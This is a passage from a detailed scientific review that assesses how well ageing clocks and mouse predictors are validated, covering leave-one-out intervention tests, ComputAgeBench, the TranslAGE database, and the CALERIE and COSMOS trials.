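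Ergothioneine, an antioxidant, was sixth on that list, and in the follow-up it was the most influential metabolite in the brain. All five treatments raised its level in plasma and brain. It may protect the mice. But mammals cannot make it and have to get it from food, so the increase may only show that treated mice absorb certain nutrients better. Even then, it could be useful for screening drugs, provided that ineffective drugs do not raise it too.

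Badenoch and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that they had no samples from mice on ineffective drugs, and they say in the follow-up that experiments with such drugs are in progress. The results will largely determine whether the method is useful. Suppose a screen picks out all of the roughly 15% of candidate drugs that lengthen life in the Interventions Testing Program. If it also picks out every ineffective drug, 15% of its selections will work, the same as with no screen. If it picks out only one ineffective drug in ten, about 64% of its selections will work.

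### Other weaknesses of the design

The study had only five treatments. More mice on rapamycin would give a more precise estimate for rapamycin, but would not show whether the method works for a sixth drug. The five tests also overlap, since any two training sets share three treatments and all the controls. Some of the treatments are also similar. Acarbose and canagliflozin are both diabetes drugs that limit blood sugar, and when the team left one out, the other was still in the training data, so a stricter test would leave out both.

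The left-out treatments also influenced the choice of method. Badenoch and colleagues ran the novel intervention test with five algorithms on the six data sets, which gave 30 results for each algorithm. They chose XGBoost because it was the only one to find a significant benefit in all 30. Another algorithm, which estimates each mouse's gain from the mice most similar to it, missed the benefit in 8 of the 30 and estimated a negative effect for acarbose in two data sets. The team could not use these treatments for an unbiased test of XGBoost because they had used them to select it. None of the five treatments meets the strict definition of a held-out intervention, which is one that played no part in building, selecting or tuning the proxy.

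The follow-up corrected part of this problem. For each left-out treatment, the team chose the number of trees using only the other groups, so the left-out mice could not affect that setting. But they kept XGBoost and reused the same plasma data. They also chose the number of trees by random cross-validation, which favours settings that work well on new mice given treatments already in the training data. They could have left out a second treatment at this stage to favour settings that work on new treatments.

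Another problem is that different models scored the treated mice and the controls. Each treated mouse's score came from a model trained without any mice given that treatment. The controls' scores came from tenfold cross-validation on the whole data set, so each control was scored by a model trained on most of the other controls, all labelled zero. Those may have included mice from the same cage or batch, which would pull the control's score towards zero. The treated mice had no cage or batch mates in the training data. A new batch of untreated mice might therefore also have scored above the controls, as the untreated females did.

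The peptide results suggest that this may have mattered. In ordinary cross-validation on all the mice, the peptide models distinguished only acarbose and calorie restriction from controls, plus canagliflozin in the smaller data set. In the novel intervention test, the same kind of model distinguished all five treatments. A treatment should be harder to distinguish from controls when it is missing from the training data. Badenoch and colleagues call the peptide result noteworthy but do not explain it. They could check for an artefact by holding out some of the controls with each treatment and scoring both with the same model. The mutants and their littermates were scored this way, which is another reason to give the mutant result more weight.

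### Aging rate indicators

Austad and colleagues use life-extending treatments to find individual traits instead of training a model. They look for traits that differ from controls in every kind of slow-ageing mouse, and call them aging rate indicators. They compare a clock that estimates biological age to a car's odometer, which records distance travelled, and their indicators to its speedometer. Researchers need two clock readings, taken a long time apart, to see whether a drug slows ageing. They should need only one reading of an aging rate indicator, because it is supposed to shift to a new level soon after an effective treatment begins.

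The search covered ten kinds of slow-ageing mice: calorie-restricted mice, five kinds of mutant, and mice given one of four drugs. It led to 12 candidate indicators.

| Where | Change in slow-ageing mice |
|---|---|
| Brown and white fat | More of the mitochondrial protein UCP1 |
| Macrophages, a type of immune cell, in fat | A shift that reduces inflammatory signals |
| Muscle | More FNDC5, a protein from which the body makes the hormone irisin |
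| Liver | More GPLD1, an enzyme that may improve cognition after exercise |
| Brain | More BDNF and more doublecortin, proteins that may protect brain cells and support new ones |
| Liver, heart, muscle and kidney | Less activity of mTORC1, the protein complex that rapamycin inhibits |
| Signalling inside cells | Less activity in two pathways, MEK/ERK and MEK3/p38 |
| Protein production | More of the proteins that cells make by cap-independent translation, an alternative way of reading messenger RNA |

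A candidate has to differ from controls in several, and preferably all, kinds of slow-ageing mice, but it may rise, fall or stay the same with age. Many of the candidates came from a short list of traits with known or suspected links to disease. A broad search of tissue proteins in seven kinds of slow-ageing mice found none that changed significantly in all seven. The narrow search may have succeeded because it started from good guesses, while the broad one had to correct for thousands of comparisons. But a narrow search is more open to selective choice of traits.

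The candidate indicators came from the ten kinds of mice, so those mice cannot also provide an independent test. Two other findings come closer to an independent test. Mice on a diet low in the amino acid isoleucine, which also lengthens life, showed similar changes in the mTOR and MEK pathways. When researchers injected newborn Ames dwarf mice with growth hormone for six weeks, the mice lost both their longer lifespan and the changes in the indicators, although they still carried the mutation. This makes it unlikely that the indicators merely reflect the mutation, though growth hormone may affect the indicators and lifespan by separate routes.

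There is already one exception among the ten. Rapamycin does not raise UCP1 in white fat, and earlier studies found that the drug lowers it. A screen that required every indicator to change would reject rapamycin. Austad and colleagues attribute the exception to a separate effect of the drug on fat. That is plausible, but any effective drug might have such an effect, so researchers need to decide in advance how many indicators must change.

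They also suggest that some metabolites from the novel intervention test could become indicators, because all five treatments shift them in the same direction. This is weaker evidence than it seems. With six groups of equal size, a metabolite that responded to none of the treatments would still have all five treated averages on the same side of the control average one time in three, since the control group is as likely as any other to have the highest or lowest average. With a very large control group, this would happen one time in 16. In the follow-up, all five treatments shifted 5 of the 20 most influential metabolites in the liver in the same direction, which could be due to chance. The result in the brain, 12 out of 20, is more persuasive.

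The comparison to a speedometer also assumes that early differences in treated mice reflect slower ageing, which is unsettled. Xie and colleagues found that treatments which made old mice look younger often changed young mice by a similar amount, and took this as evidence that the treatments had not slowed ageing. Austad and colleagues see early changes in treated mice as signs of a slow-ageing state. A difference at 12 months fits both views. To show that an indicator measures the speed of ageing, researchers would have to find that animals with more favourable readings later decline more slowly.

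Austad and colleagues say one test still to be done is to measure the indicators in untreated adult mice and check whether the mice with more favourable readings stay fit for longer and live longer. Researchers could do this only with indicators in the blood, because sampling most tissues means killing the mouse, and so far only irisin and GPLD1 can be measured in plasma. Most of the published results come from one laboratory group and one stock of mice, so other laboratories need to repeat them. It is also unclear how soon the indicators change after treatment starts and whether they still work in old animals, since at least one of them, UCP1, declines with age.

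The most important gap, as in the novel intervention test, is the lack of ineffective treatments. Austad and colleagues expect some of the indicators to respond to influences other than slower ageing. Exercise, for instance, might raise BDNF in the brain or FNDC5 in muscle. If the indicators can separate effective drugs from ineffective ones, the authors estimate that a study could take about a quarter as long as a lifespan study and cost about a twentieth as much.

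### A liver marker that does not change with age

Hahn, Stubbs and colleagues (2018), in *Hepatic gene body hypermethylation is a shared epigenetic signature of murine longevity*, had already looked for a marker of this kind in DNA methylation. They compared the livers of old mice under three life-extending conditions (dietary restriction, rapamycin and the Ames dwarf mutation) with those of untreated mice. The team divided the genome into more than 900,000 overlapping stretches of 50 CpG sites each. Nine stretches had gained methylation under all three conditions, and none had lost it under all three. Five of the nine normally lose methylation with age, so a gain there could simply mean the mice had aged more slowly. They kept the other four stretches as their marker.

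A clock fitted to chronological age would probably not include these four regions, because their methylation does not change consistently with age. A trait can therefore distinguish long-lived mice from others of the same age without being useful for estimating age.

The team then tested the marker on mice they had not used to select it. It showed the expected gain in restricted UM-HET3 mice and in a new batch of the restricted strain used in the selection. The selection had already included restriction and both strains, since it also used UM-HET3 mice on rapamycin, so only the combination of restriction with UM-HET3 was new. The team also tested an intervention they had not used in the selection, by comparing four long-lived females that lacked the gene *Irs1*, which is involved in insulin signalling, with four normal mice. Of the 80 CpG sites they measured, 32 had significantly more methylation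 in the mutants and 12 had less.

This was an early version of the novel intervention test, but the evidence is weak. The significance test compared sites instead of mice. Sites within a region tend to change together, so 80 sites from eight mice provide far less evidence than 80 independent measurements. One of the four regions showed no consistent change in most of the long-lived mice and looked like a false positive. Leaving it out improved the results, but that choice relied partly on data from the *Irs1* mutants, so they were no longer an independent test of the remaining three regions. The *Irs1* mutation also affects the same broad network of growth and insulin signals as the Ames dwarf mutation and rapamycin, so the test did not hold out a whole class of interventions.

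The marker had already shifted in dwarf mice at 2 months of age, but not in mice that had been on dietary restriction for two months. Hahn and colleagues take the second result as evidence for the marker, because restricting rats' diets only between the ages of 2 and 6 months does not lengthen their lives. But a marker that responded slowly to restriction would have given the same result, and could not provide the immediate reading they hoped for. The team found no sign that the marker worked in blood, although the available data covered only about half of its sites.

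### Gene-expression predictors

Tyshkovskiy and colleagues addressed the main weakness of the novel intervention test by including treatments that do not lengthen life. They measured gene activity in the livers of 170 mice aged 22 months from the Interventions Testing Program. The mice had received one of 20 drug treatments or none. Some of the treatments lengthen life in one or both sexes, while others, such as minocycline and nicotinamide riboside, have no significant effect. They combined these measurements with published data for a total of 4,539 samples from 26 tissues and 79 interventions, some of which shorten life.

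They fitted the Gompertz law to each group's survival curve. Each animal's target was the logarithm of the fitted risk of death at the age when it was sampled. If two mice are both sampled at 22 months, and the fitted risk in one mouse's group is half that in the other's, their targets differ by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. As in the study by Badenoch and colleagues, animals of the same age in the same group have the same target. But a drug that does not affect survival leaves the target almost unchanged, so a model that detected only whether an animal was treated would fit these data badly.

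The team also fitted a clock to the chronological ages of untreated animals and compared it with the mortality predictor on data sets left out of training. Both correlated with age at about 0.85. The chronological clock gave higher ages to animals under life-shortening interventions, but it did not distinguish animals under life-extending ones from controls. The mortality predictor distinguished both groups from controls in the correct direction. Its estimates correlated with the interventions' effects on maximum lifespan at about −0.53, compared with −0.36 for the chronological clock.

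Two genes help to explain the difference. *Igf1*, which encodes a growth factor, becomes less active with age, but lower activity is also associated with longer life. *Fmo3* becomes slightly more active with age, and higher activity is associated with longer life. Some changes with age may compensate for damage. A clock fitted to age would tend to treat a fall in *Igf1* activity as a sign of being older, even when a life-extending treatment had caused it. A model also trained on treated animals can weight the gene more appropriately.

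*Nature* published a later version, *Universal transcriptomic hallmarks of mammalian ageing and mortality*, in May 2026. In a commentary summarised by Nature Asia, João Pedro de Magalhães cautions that the genes in these predictors may cause ageing or may only be by-products of it. A by-product would be good enough for screening drugs if it responded reliably to new treatments that slow ageing and to no others.

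Leaving out one data set does not fully test whether a predictor works on a new treatment, because other studies of the same treatment may remain in the training data. A predictor could do well on one study of calorie restriction because it was fitted to several others. With 79 interventions, researchers could instead leave out every study of a treatment, or a whole class such as all the growth hormone mutants. They could also leave out the ineffective drugs one at a time and check that the predictor shows no benefit from each.

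## Tests of human clocks without a proven life-extending treatment

Researchers can test a mouse clock with drugs that lengthen life and drugs that do not. They cannot yet test a human clock this way, because nobody has proved that any treatment slows human ageing. Some researchers instead check whether a clock gives higher ages to patients with an illness known to shorten life. Others apply clocks to blood samples from trials of treatments that might slow ageing, and check whether the predicted ages fall.

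### Diseases that shorten life

Kriukov and colleagues built ComputAgeBench to test clocks on diseases they call aging-accelerating conditions, which must meet three criteria. The disease must shorten life even with treatment. It must be chronic, so that it has time to change DNA methylation. It must also affect the whole body, so that signs of it should appear in blood, saliva or cells from inside the cheek. In addition, the early deaths must result mainly from processes in the body, not from poverty or self-destructive behaviour.

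These criteria exclude some conditions that researchers often use to test clocks. People with schizophrenia die early, but partly from suicide and drug use. The life expectancy of people with Down syndrome rose by more than 450% between 1960 and 2007 without a cure, so many of the earlier deaths must have had social causes. Cancer is excluded because tumour cells share some features with stem cells, so a clock might underestimate their age.

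Kriukov and colleagues also looked for conditions that lengthen human life and found none. People with Laron syndrome, an inherited insensitivity to growth hormone, seem to be protected against some diseases of old age but do not live longer than average. Mice without the growth hormone receptor do live longer. ComputAgeBench can therefore test whether a clock's reading rises when it should, but not whether it falls.

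The team searched a public archive for the chosen conditions and found 667 entries. The 66 data sets that met their requirements for open access, sample type and size cover 19 conditions. Fifteen of the data sets concern HIV, ten rheumatoid arthritis and eight multiple sclerosis. Nine conditions, including type 2 diabetes, have only one data set each. All but one of the data sets come from blood. The team made sure no clock in the comparison had been trained on any of this data.

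### Two tests and a score

If a data set includes healthy people, ComputAgeBench uses a two-sample test to check whether the patients' average age acceleration is significantly higher than the healthy group's. If it contains only patients, ComputAgeBench uses a one-sample test to check whether their average age acceleration is significantly above zero. Both tests include a correction for the number of data sets.

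The one-sample test is much easier to pass by accident. Laboratories process samples differently, and a clock may read several years too high on all the samples from one laboratory. In a two-sample test this error affects patients and healthy people alike and cancels out. In a one-sample test it looks like accelerated ageing. The benchmark's score therefore gives a clock less credit for one-sample results if it tends to overestimate the ages of healthy people:

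score = T₂ + T₁·(1 − max(0, bias)/error)

Here T₂ and T₁ are the numbers of two-sample and one-sample tests that the clock passed. The bias is the median age acceleration of healthy people across all the data sets, and the error is the median absolute value of their age acceleration. If a clock overestimates nearly every healthy person's age, the bias is almost as large as the error, and the one-sample results count for almost nothing.

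PhenoAgeV2, a later version of PhenoAge, passed 20 two-sample and 9 one-sample tests. It underestimates healthy people's ages by 2.6 years, which is not penalized, so its score is 20 + 9 = 29. GrimAgeV2, a later version of GrimAge, passed 14 two-sample and 20 one-sample tests. It overestimates healthy people's ages by 9.3 years and has an error of 9.8 years, so the penalty reduces its score to 14 + 20·(1 − 9.3/9.8), or about 15. Without the penalty, it would have scored 34 and come first.

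The table gives the results for seven of the 13 clocks. V1 marks an original version and V2 a later one.

| Clock | Generation | Two-sample tests passed | One-sample tests passed | Error (years) | Bias (years) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhenoAgeV2 | Second | 20 | 9 | 7.6 | −2.6 | 29.0 |
| GrimAgeV1 | Second | 14 | 15 | 7.5 | +5.7 | 17.4 |
| PhenoAgeV1 | Second | 9 | 7 | 8.0 | −4.2 | 16.0 |
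| GrimAgeV2 | Second | 14 | 20 | 9.8 | +9.3 | 15.1 |
| HorvathV1 | First | 3 | 12 | 5.4 | −0.1 | 15.0 |
| HorvathV2 | First | 5 | 12 | 4.1 | +1.1 | 13.9 |
| Hannum | First | 1 | 17 | 7.5 | +6.3 | 3.7 |

The two-sample results are a better guide than the score, which makes GrimAgeV2 and HorvathV1 look equally good although GrimAgeV2 passed 14 two-sample tests and HorvathV1 only three. Most of HorvathV1's score comes from one-sample tests, and its low overall bias does not make those results reliable. A clock that reads five years too high on one laboratory's samples and five years too low on another's has no average bias, but it could pass a one-sample test on the first laboratory's data whatever disease the patients had.

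By that measure, the second-generation clocks did better, passing between 9 and 20 two-sample tests each, while no first-generation clock passed more than 6. HorvathV1 and HorvathV2 estimated the ages of healthy people most accurately but rarely distinguished patients from healthy people, as expected from the biomarker paradox.

### What the clocks detected and missed

Even PhenoAgeV2 passed fewer than half of the two-sample tests, and no clock detected cardiovascular or metabolic disease in these tests after the correction. This is a serious gap because heart disease and diabetes are among the most important illnesses of later life, but the evidence for it is limited. ComputAgeBench has only six cardiovascular data sets (three on atherosclerosis, two on stroke and one on ischaemic heart disease) and six metabolic ones, four of them on extreme obesity. A data set could qualify with as few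 as five patients, and a clock could easily miss a real difference in a group that small.

Kriukov and colleagues suggest other reasons why every clock failed on some data sets. The data may have differed too much from the clocks' training data, the disease may not speed up ageing in blood, or organs may age at such different rates that a single number cannot describe them all. These explanations are reasonable, but they weaken the benchmark. If nobody knows whether diabetes makes blood age faster, we can't tell whether a clock that detects faster ageing in people with diabetes is more accurate than one that doesn't.

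Most of the clocks did detect diseases of the immune system, a category consisting largely of HIV data sets. But methylation in a blood sample comes from immune cells, and HIV infects and destroys some of them. Different types of immune cell have different methylation patterns, so losing one type changes the sample's average even if no cell has aged. A clock that responded only to HIV could score up to 15 on this benchmark, about the same as GrimAgeV2.

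The problem extends beyond HIV. In rheumatoid arthritis, multiple sclerosis, inflammatory bowel disease and tuberculosis, the immune system is attacking the body or fighting an infection. Together with HIV, these diseases account for 40 of the 66 data sets. PhenoAge was built from blood measures that include C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, so it may distinguish patients with arthritis by their inflammation. Clocks may therefore score well on the benchmark by detecting immune activity in blood, which is only one part of ageing.

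### Why an intervention would be a stronger test

A comparison of patients with healthy people is observational. Patients may smoke more, weigh more or have less money than the healthy volunteers, and most of them take drugs for their illness. Any of these differences could change methylation, and a randomised trial would tend to even them out. The comparison is also weak evidence about whether a clock would respond correctly to a drug, just as the link between irregular heartbeats and death did not show what suppressing the beats would do.

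ComputAgeBench includes no null conditions, such as a chronic illness that is unpleasant but does not shorten life, so a clock that gave a higher age to anyone unwell would pass every test. Data on patients with severe migraine or hay fever, for example, might expose such a clock, if researchers could first establish that these patients live as long as other people.

Treating one of the diseases would bring the test closer to an intervention of known effect. Antiretroviral drugs, for example, greatly lengthen the lives of people with HIV. *Turning back time* (Johnson and Sinclair, 2026), whose first author works at Tally Health, reviews 41 human studies. In one of them, PhenoAge and GrimAge both fell in 168 people with HIV over 96 weeks of antiretroviral therapy. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the drugs also allow the immune cells to recover, which would shift a blood-based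 clock whether or not the rest of the body was ageing more slowly. A clock built from another tissue would give more convincing evidence.

### Trials of treatments that might slow ageing

*Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* (Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest collection of human intervention data. Its database, TranslAGE, contains 51 studies with 3,128 blood samples taken before and after treatment. The treatments include diets, exercise programmes, supplements, procedures such as hyperbaric oxygen therapy, and drugs such as metformin, rapamycin and semaglutide.

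Earlier studies each reported a different selection of clocks, so their results were hard to compare, and a study could easily leave out a clock that had not responded. Sehgal and colleagues calculated the same 16 clocks for every study. They removed the part of each reading that chronological age explained, then divided the remainder by its standard deviation in a large American survey to put all the clocks on a common scale. On this scale, a change of 0.2 corresponds to roughly one year for the best-known clocks. They tested whether each clock had changed significantly between the two samples.

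To judge each intervention as a whole, the team averaged its effects on the 16 clocks and tested whether the average differed from zero. Of the interventions, 19 significantly lowered the clocks, 5 significantly raised them and 26 had no significant effect. These published counts add up to 50, although the analysis covered 51 interventions. After correction for multiple testing, 13 interventions still significantly lowered the clocks and 3 still raised them.

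DunedinPACE responded most often, with a significant fall in 16 interventions and a rise in one. If the treatments had done nothing and the statistical tests had worked as intended, chance would have produced only one or two significant falls among 51 interventions. The second-generation and pace-of-ageing clocks generally fell more consistently than the first-generation clocks, which rose about as often as they fell. But the average changes were small. PCGrimAge, a version of GrimAge designed to give steadier readings, fell by 0.078 on average, which the team converted to four or five months.

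Different clocks responded to different types of treatment. DunedinPACE fell in 8 of 15 lifestyle interventions, while GrimAgeV2 changed in only one. GrimAgeV2 fell in 8 of 14 drug interventions, more than any other clock, and DunedinPACE responded to fewer drugs than most of the newer clocks. A company testing a drug could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which of the two clocks it used.

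### Responsiveness and validity

Sehgal and colleagues reasoned that, since all the interventions were meant to counter ageing, a responsive clock should show a fall in biological age when the results are pooled. This reasoning holds for responsiveness, but the team chose studies of treatments hypothesised to promote longevity, and nobody knows which of those hypotheses are true. If a clock's estimate falls after a treatment that does not slow ageing, the analysis counts that false response as a success.

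If the treatments in TranslAGE slow ageing as often as the drugs in the Interventions Testing Program lengthen life in mice, about 15% of the time, then only about 8 of the 51 work, and a perfect clock's reading would fall in about eight studies. If a clock's reading fell in 16, at least half of those falls would be false. The true number of treatments that slow ageing may be much higher, since the database includes exercise and effective treatments for disease. Until researchers know that number, they cannot tell whether the clock whose reading falls most often is the best one or the one most easily disturbed. The team's recommendation to prefer DunedinPACE and PCGrimAge in trials is sound for someone who wants a measure that changes, but it does not show that a change in either means a longer life.

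The database includes stopping smoking, a treatment whose benefit few would dispute. People who stop live longer on average than people who continue. Yet of the five newer clocks that Sehgal and colleagues found most reliable, only SystemsAge fell significantly after people stopped smoking. PCGrimAge did not, although GrimAge includes an estimate of smoking history. That estimate reflects how much a person has smoked over a lifetime, so it may change too slowly for a short study to detect. Another possible explanation is that stopping smoking removes a cause of disease without slowing ageing. Still, this test bears more directly on a clock's validity than a fall after a supplement of unknown value.

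Some negative results are equally hard to interpret. Johnson and Sinclair list rapamycin among the treatments that had no detectable effect on the newer clocks in people. The drug may not slow human ageing at the doses used, or the clocks may have missed its benefit. Johnson and Sinclair also report that repeated plasmapheresis, which removes plasma from the blood, raised DunedinPACE and two versions of GrimAge in 34 healthy people. Moqri and colleagues had named plasma replacement as one of the most promising treatments for ageing. The higher readings may reflect real harm, or they may be wrong about a treatment that slows ageing.

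### Before-and-after comparisons

Another weakness of the TranslAGE analysis is that it compares people with themselves before treatment. Some of the original trials had control groups, but the main tests do not subtract the change in those groups. Suppose that after six months, estimates of biological age have fallen by two years in arthritis patients on a drug and by a year and a half in similar patients on a placebo. The drug accounts for only half a year of the drop, but a before-and-after test would attribute the full two years to it.

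Patients on placebo could well improve, because people often enter a trial when their illness is at its worst and many would get better anyway. Participants may also eat better or drink less because they know someone is monitoring their health. One of the semaglutide data sets in TranslAGE comes from clients of a private clinic who sent in their own samples for testing. People who pay for a weight-loss drug and a biological age test may be changing other habits at the same time.

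Sehgal and colleagues partly addressed this by analysing four control data sets and nine data sets on events expected to speed up ageing. Clock readings showed no significant overall change in the controls and rose in the other nine, which makes a drift in all the readings less likely. But four control data sets cannot show what would have happened to each group of patients without treatment.

The strongest results came from the ten studies of people with a disease, in which PCGrimAge fell by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.043 in the 41 studies of healthy people. No clock fell significantly on average in healthy people after correction for multiple testing. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that sick people have more room to improve. That may be true, but natural recovery and the relief of a particular disease would produce the same pattern. Geroprotectors are also meant largely for people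 who are still healthy.

### Agreement between clocks

Sehgal and colleagues argue that a false positive is unlikely to recur across several clocks and studies, so they propose two rules for recognising a genuine effect. Clocks of the same generation should change in the same direction and by a similar amount, and a second study of the treatment should find changes in the same clocks. Drugs that block TNF, a protein that promotes inflammation, satisfied both rules in patients with arthritis and in patients with inflammatory bowel disease. Two Mediterranean diets also satisfied both in healthy people. Senolytics, drugs intended to clear worn-out cells, satisfied neither rule in five studies.

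Agreement among the clocks is good protection against random error in a single clock but poor protection against an error they share. Thirteen of the 16 are versions of only six designs, with three versions of GrimAge and two of each of the other five. All 16 readings also come from the same blood sample, so a change in the mix of blood cells could move many of them together.

The team acknowledges this overlap when explaining its correction for multiple testing. They write that clocks often rely on the same CpG sites and capture similar signals, so 16 clocks amount to fewer than 16 independent tests. This is a fair argument for a milder correction, but it also means that agreement among the clocks cannot count as independent confirmation. The paper further claims that the usual threshold of 0.05 is close to a properly corrected one. Because the correction divides 0.05 by the number of independent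 tests, this would be true only if all the clocks and interventions together amounted to about one test.

The overlap also affects the count of 19 interventions that lowered the clocks. The test behind that count treats the 16 clocks as 16 separate measurements and judges the average effect by how much the clocks differ from one another. An error common to all of them shifts the average without making them differ more, so the test overlooks it. If the errors of any two clocks have a correlation r, the true uncertainty of the average exceeds the calculated one by a factor of

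√((1 + 15r)/(1 − r))

With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 4, and a treatment with no effect would appear significant about 60% of the time. With a correlation of 0.2, it would still appear significant about 35% of the time. The actual correlations may be higher or lower, but the usual 5% false-positive rate is not realistic.

Shared random errors cannot explain the whole pattern, however, because they would raise the clocks' age estimates as often as they lowered them. If each of the 24 significant results had been equally likely to be a rise or a fall, 19 or more falls would occur only about three times in a thousand. Something lowered the estimates across these studies, whether slower ageing, relief from disease or some other change between the first and second samples.

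The result for TNF blockers shows why a repeated finding can still mislead. GrimAgeV2 includes an estimate of C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation, so drugs that reduce inflammation should lower the reading in both arthritis and bowel disease, even if they do nothing for ageing. Sehgal and colleagues point out that blocking TNF has also lengthened life in mice. That is better evidence for the drugs than the clock readings because it comes from deaths. Sehgal and colleagues also repeated the analysis after adjusting for estimated proportions of different blood cells, and nearly all the clocks that had responded still did. This makes a change in the mix of cells a less likely explanation, but the adjustment would not remove the effect of a change in how active the cells are, which an anti-inflammatory drug might be expected to alter.

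The team concedes much of this, and lists as a limitation that changes in second-generation clocks may reflect inflammation or general health rather than ageing itself. The studies differed widely in quality, size, length and participants, and the team did not process the raw data uniformly. Nobody has established how large a change in a clock would matter to a patient, and the team says it is still unclear whether short-term changes lead to less disease or longer life. Sehgal said in *Comparing the Responsiveness of Epigenetic Aging Biomarkers*, an article on lifespan.io, that scientists could test treatments much faster "if these new biomarkers are eventually validated".

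Some of the paper's authors work for TruDiagnostic, a methylation testing company that supplied the private data sets and benefits if clocks appear to respond to treatment. Companies also sponsored several of the studies in the database, including dōTERRA for an essential oil, Optigenex for a supplement and Minicircle for a gene therapy. These interests don't make the results wrong, and the paper reports many treatments that had no effect. But an independent group should repeat the analysis, with comparisons against control groups wherever the trials had them.

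### Calorie restriction in the CALERIE trial

Randomised trials avoid the problems of before-and-after comparisons. The best-known one with clock results is CALERIE, which *The CALERIE™ Genomic Data Resource* describes as the first randomised trial of calorie restriction in healthy people who were not obese. CALERIE assigned 220 adults, in a 2:1 ratio, to eat 25% fewer calories than usual or to eat as they liked for two years. *Epigenome-wide Association Study Analysis of Calorie Restriction in Humans* reports that the restricted group cut calories by an average of 12%.

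Waziry, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of long-term caloric restriction on DNA methylation measures of biological aging*, analysed the blood samples after the trial had ended. An earlier abstract, Waziry's *Does Caloric Restriction Slow the Process of Biological Aging?* (2022), compares 128 restricted participants with 69 controls on six measures. DunedinPACE fell significantly relative to the control group, by 0.3 standard deviations after one year and 0.2 after two. GrimAge and an older pace-of-ageing clock, DunedinPoAm, also moved towards slower ageing, and the remaining clocks moved slightly towards faster ageing, but none of these changes was significant.

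The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because DunedinPACE measures the pace of aging, while PhenoAge and GrimAge estimate biological age. *Effect of Long-Term Caloric Restriction on the Pace of Biological Aging* (Belsky 2023) reports a change in DunedinPACE of about 3%. Someone who ages 3% more slowly for two years ends up about three weeks younger biologically than they would otherwise have been. PhenoAge and GrimAge readings typically vary by four to six years among people of the same age. A trial that compared single readings would need more than 100,000 people in each group to detect a difference of three weeks. Comparing each person's change over time would reduce that number, but the trial would still need more than the 197 people in this analysis.

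The placebo-controlled trial of semaglutide in people with HIV casts doubt on this explanation, which assumes that PhenoAge and GrimAge change only as ageing accumulates. Johnson and Sinclair report that in 32 weeks the drug lowered PhenoAge by 4.9 years relative to placebo, and PCGrimAge by more than three years. Stopping ageing completely would have left the treated patients only about 0.6 years younger than the placebo group, or one year if the figures are annual rates, so the clocks must have responded to something other than a slower accumulation of damage. That may have been a real reversal of ageing, but the drug also causes weight loss, which could have changed the blood directly.

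DunedinPACE could likewise have responded to better metabolic health in CALERIE. Its training data included measures of the heart and metabolism, and cardiometabolic health improved in the participants who restricted calories. Their methylation also shifted away from the pattern found in people with a higher body mass index, but at sites known to change with chronological age, it shifted towards the pattern of older people. No single site changed significantly, so both findings concern small changes across many sites.

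CALERIE cannot show which clock was right, because nobody knows whether calorie restriction slows human ageing. If it does, DunedinPACE detected a real benefit that the other clocks missed. If restriction only made participants leaner and their hearts healthier, the lack of change in the other clocks may have been accurate. In mice, where restriction lengthens life, the same disagreement would have been evidence against the clocks that did not respond.

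### A large trial of vitamins and cocoa

The COSMOS trial enrolled 21,442 older Americans to test whether a daily multivitamin or a cocoa extract prevents cancer and cardiovascular disease. *Effect of cocoa flavanol supplementation for the prevention of cardiovascular disease events* reports that participants received both supplements, one supplement and a placebo, or two placebos, and that neither they nor the investigators knew which. Johnson and Sinclair summarise a later analysis by Li and colleagues, who applied clocks to samples collected from 958 participants over two years. *Natural-Product-Derived Antioxidants and DNA Methylation-Based Epigenetic Aging* reports that the researchers planned this analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

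Cocoa extract had no significant effect on any of the five clocks tested. Relative to placebo, the multivitamin lowered PCPhenoAge by 0.44 years and PCGrimAge by 0.21 years, but did not significantly change DunedinPACE.

The pattern is nearly the reverse of the one in CALERIE. The table compares three clocks across the randomised trials. It adds another randomised trial, in which 777 healthy people took omega-3 fatty acids, took vitamin D, followed an exercise programme or did some combination of these for about three years. The row for that trial gives the effect of omega-3 alone.

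| Treatment and length | People | DunedinPACE | PCPhenoAge | PCGrimAge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calorie restriction, 2 years | 197 | Lower | No significant change | No significant change |
| Multivitamin, 2 years | 958 | No significant change | Lower | Lower |
| Cocoa extract, 2 years | 958 | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Omega-3, about 3 years | 777 | Lower | Lower | No significant change |
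| Semaglutide, 32 weeks | 84 | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Calorie restriction and the multivitamin may have affected different parts of ageing, each measured by only some clocks, but the sizes of the effects are difficult to reconcile. The multivitamin's effect per year was 0.21 years on PCPhenoAge and 0.11 years on PCGrimAge. If these figures reflected slower ageing, participants taking it would have aged 11% to 21% more slowly than those on placebo. DunedinPACE detected a change of about 3% in CALERIE with far fewer people, so it should have detected a slowdown several times larger in the multivitamin trial. Either the multivitamin caused a one-off shift in the two clocks without slowing ageing, or at least one of the clocks does not measure what its name suggests. Omega-3 raises a similar doubt about two versions of GrimAge, since it lowered GrimAgeV2 but had no significant effect on PCGrimAge.

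Unlike most clock studies, COSMOS recorded illness as well as collecting blood samples. *Multivitamins in the prevention of cancer and cardiovascular disease* (Sesso, Rist and colleagues, 2022) covers the multivitamin's effect on disease in the full trial. Researchers can compare each supplement's effect on the clocks with its effect on cancer and cardiovascular disease, and see whether the supplement that lowered the clocks also did more to prevent illness. With two supplements, this comparison has only two data points. Other large trials that stored blood and followed their participants for years could add more, even if nobody had connected the treatments they tested with ageing at the time.

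## How much a passed test shows

Tests of ageing clocks usually involve only a few treatments. Badenoch and colleagues had five for their mouse predictors, and the COSMOS trial offers two for human clocks. A short calculation can estimate how strongly a run of correct answers from so few treatments supports a clock, but it overstates that support when something other than ageing could have produced the same answers.

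### Counting correct answers

If a clock has nothing to do with ageing, and its reading is as likely to rise as to fall after any treatment, the probability that the reading will fall after all five life-extending treatments in a test is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. Getting all five directions right is therefore fair evidence against pure chance, but much weaker evidence that the clock will be right about a sixth treatment.

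Let f be the clock's failure rate, the share of treatments for which it gives the wrong answer. The probability of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives a 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tests passed without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
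|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

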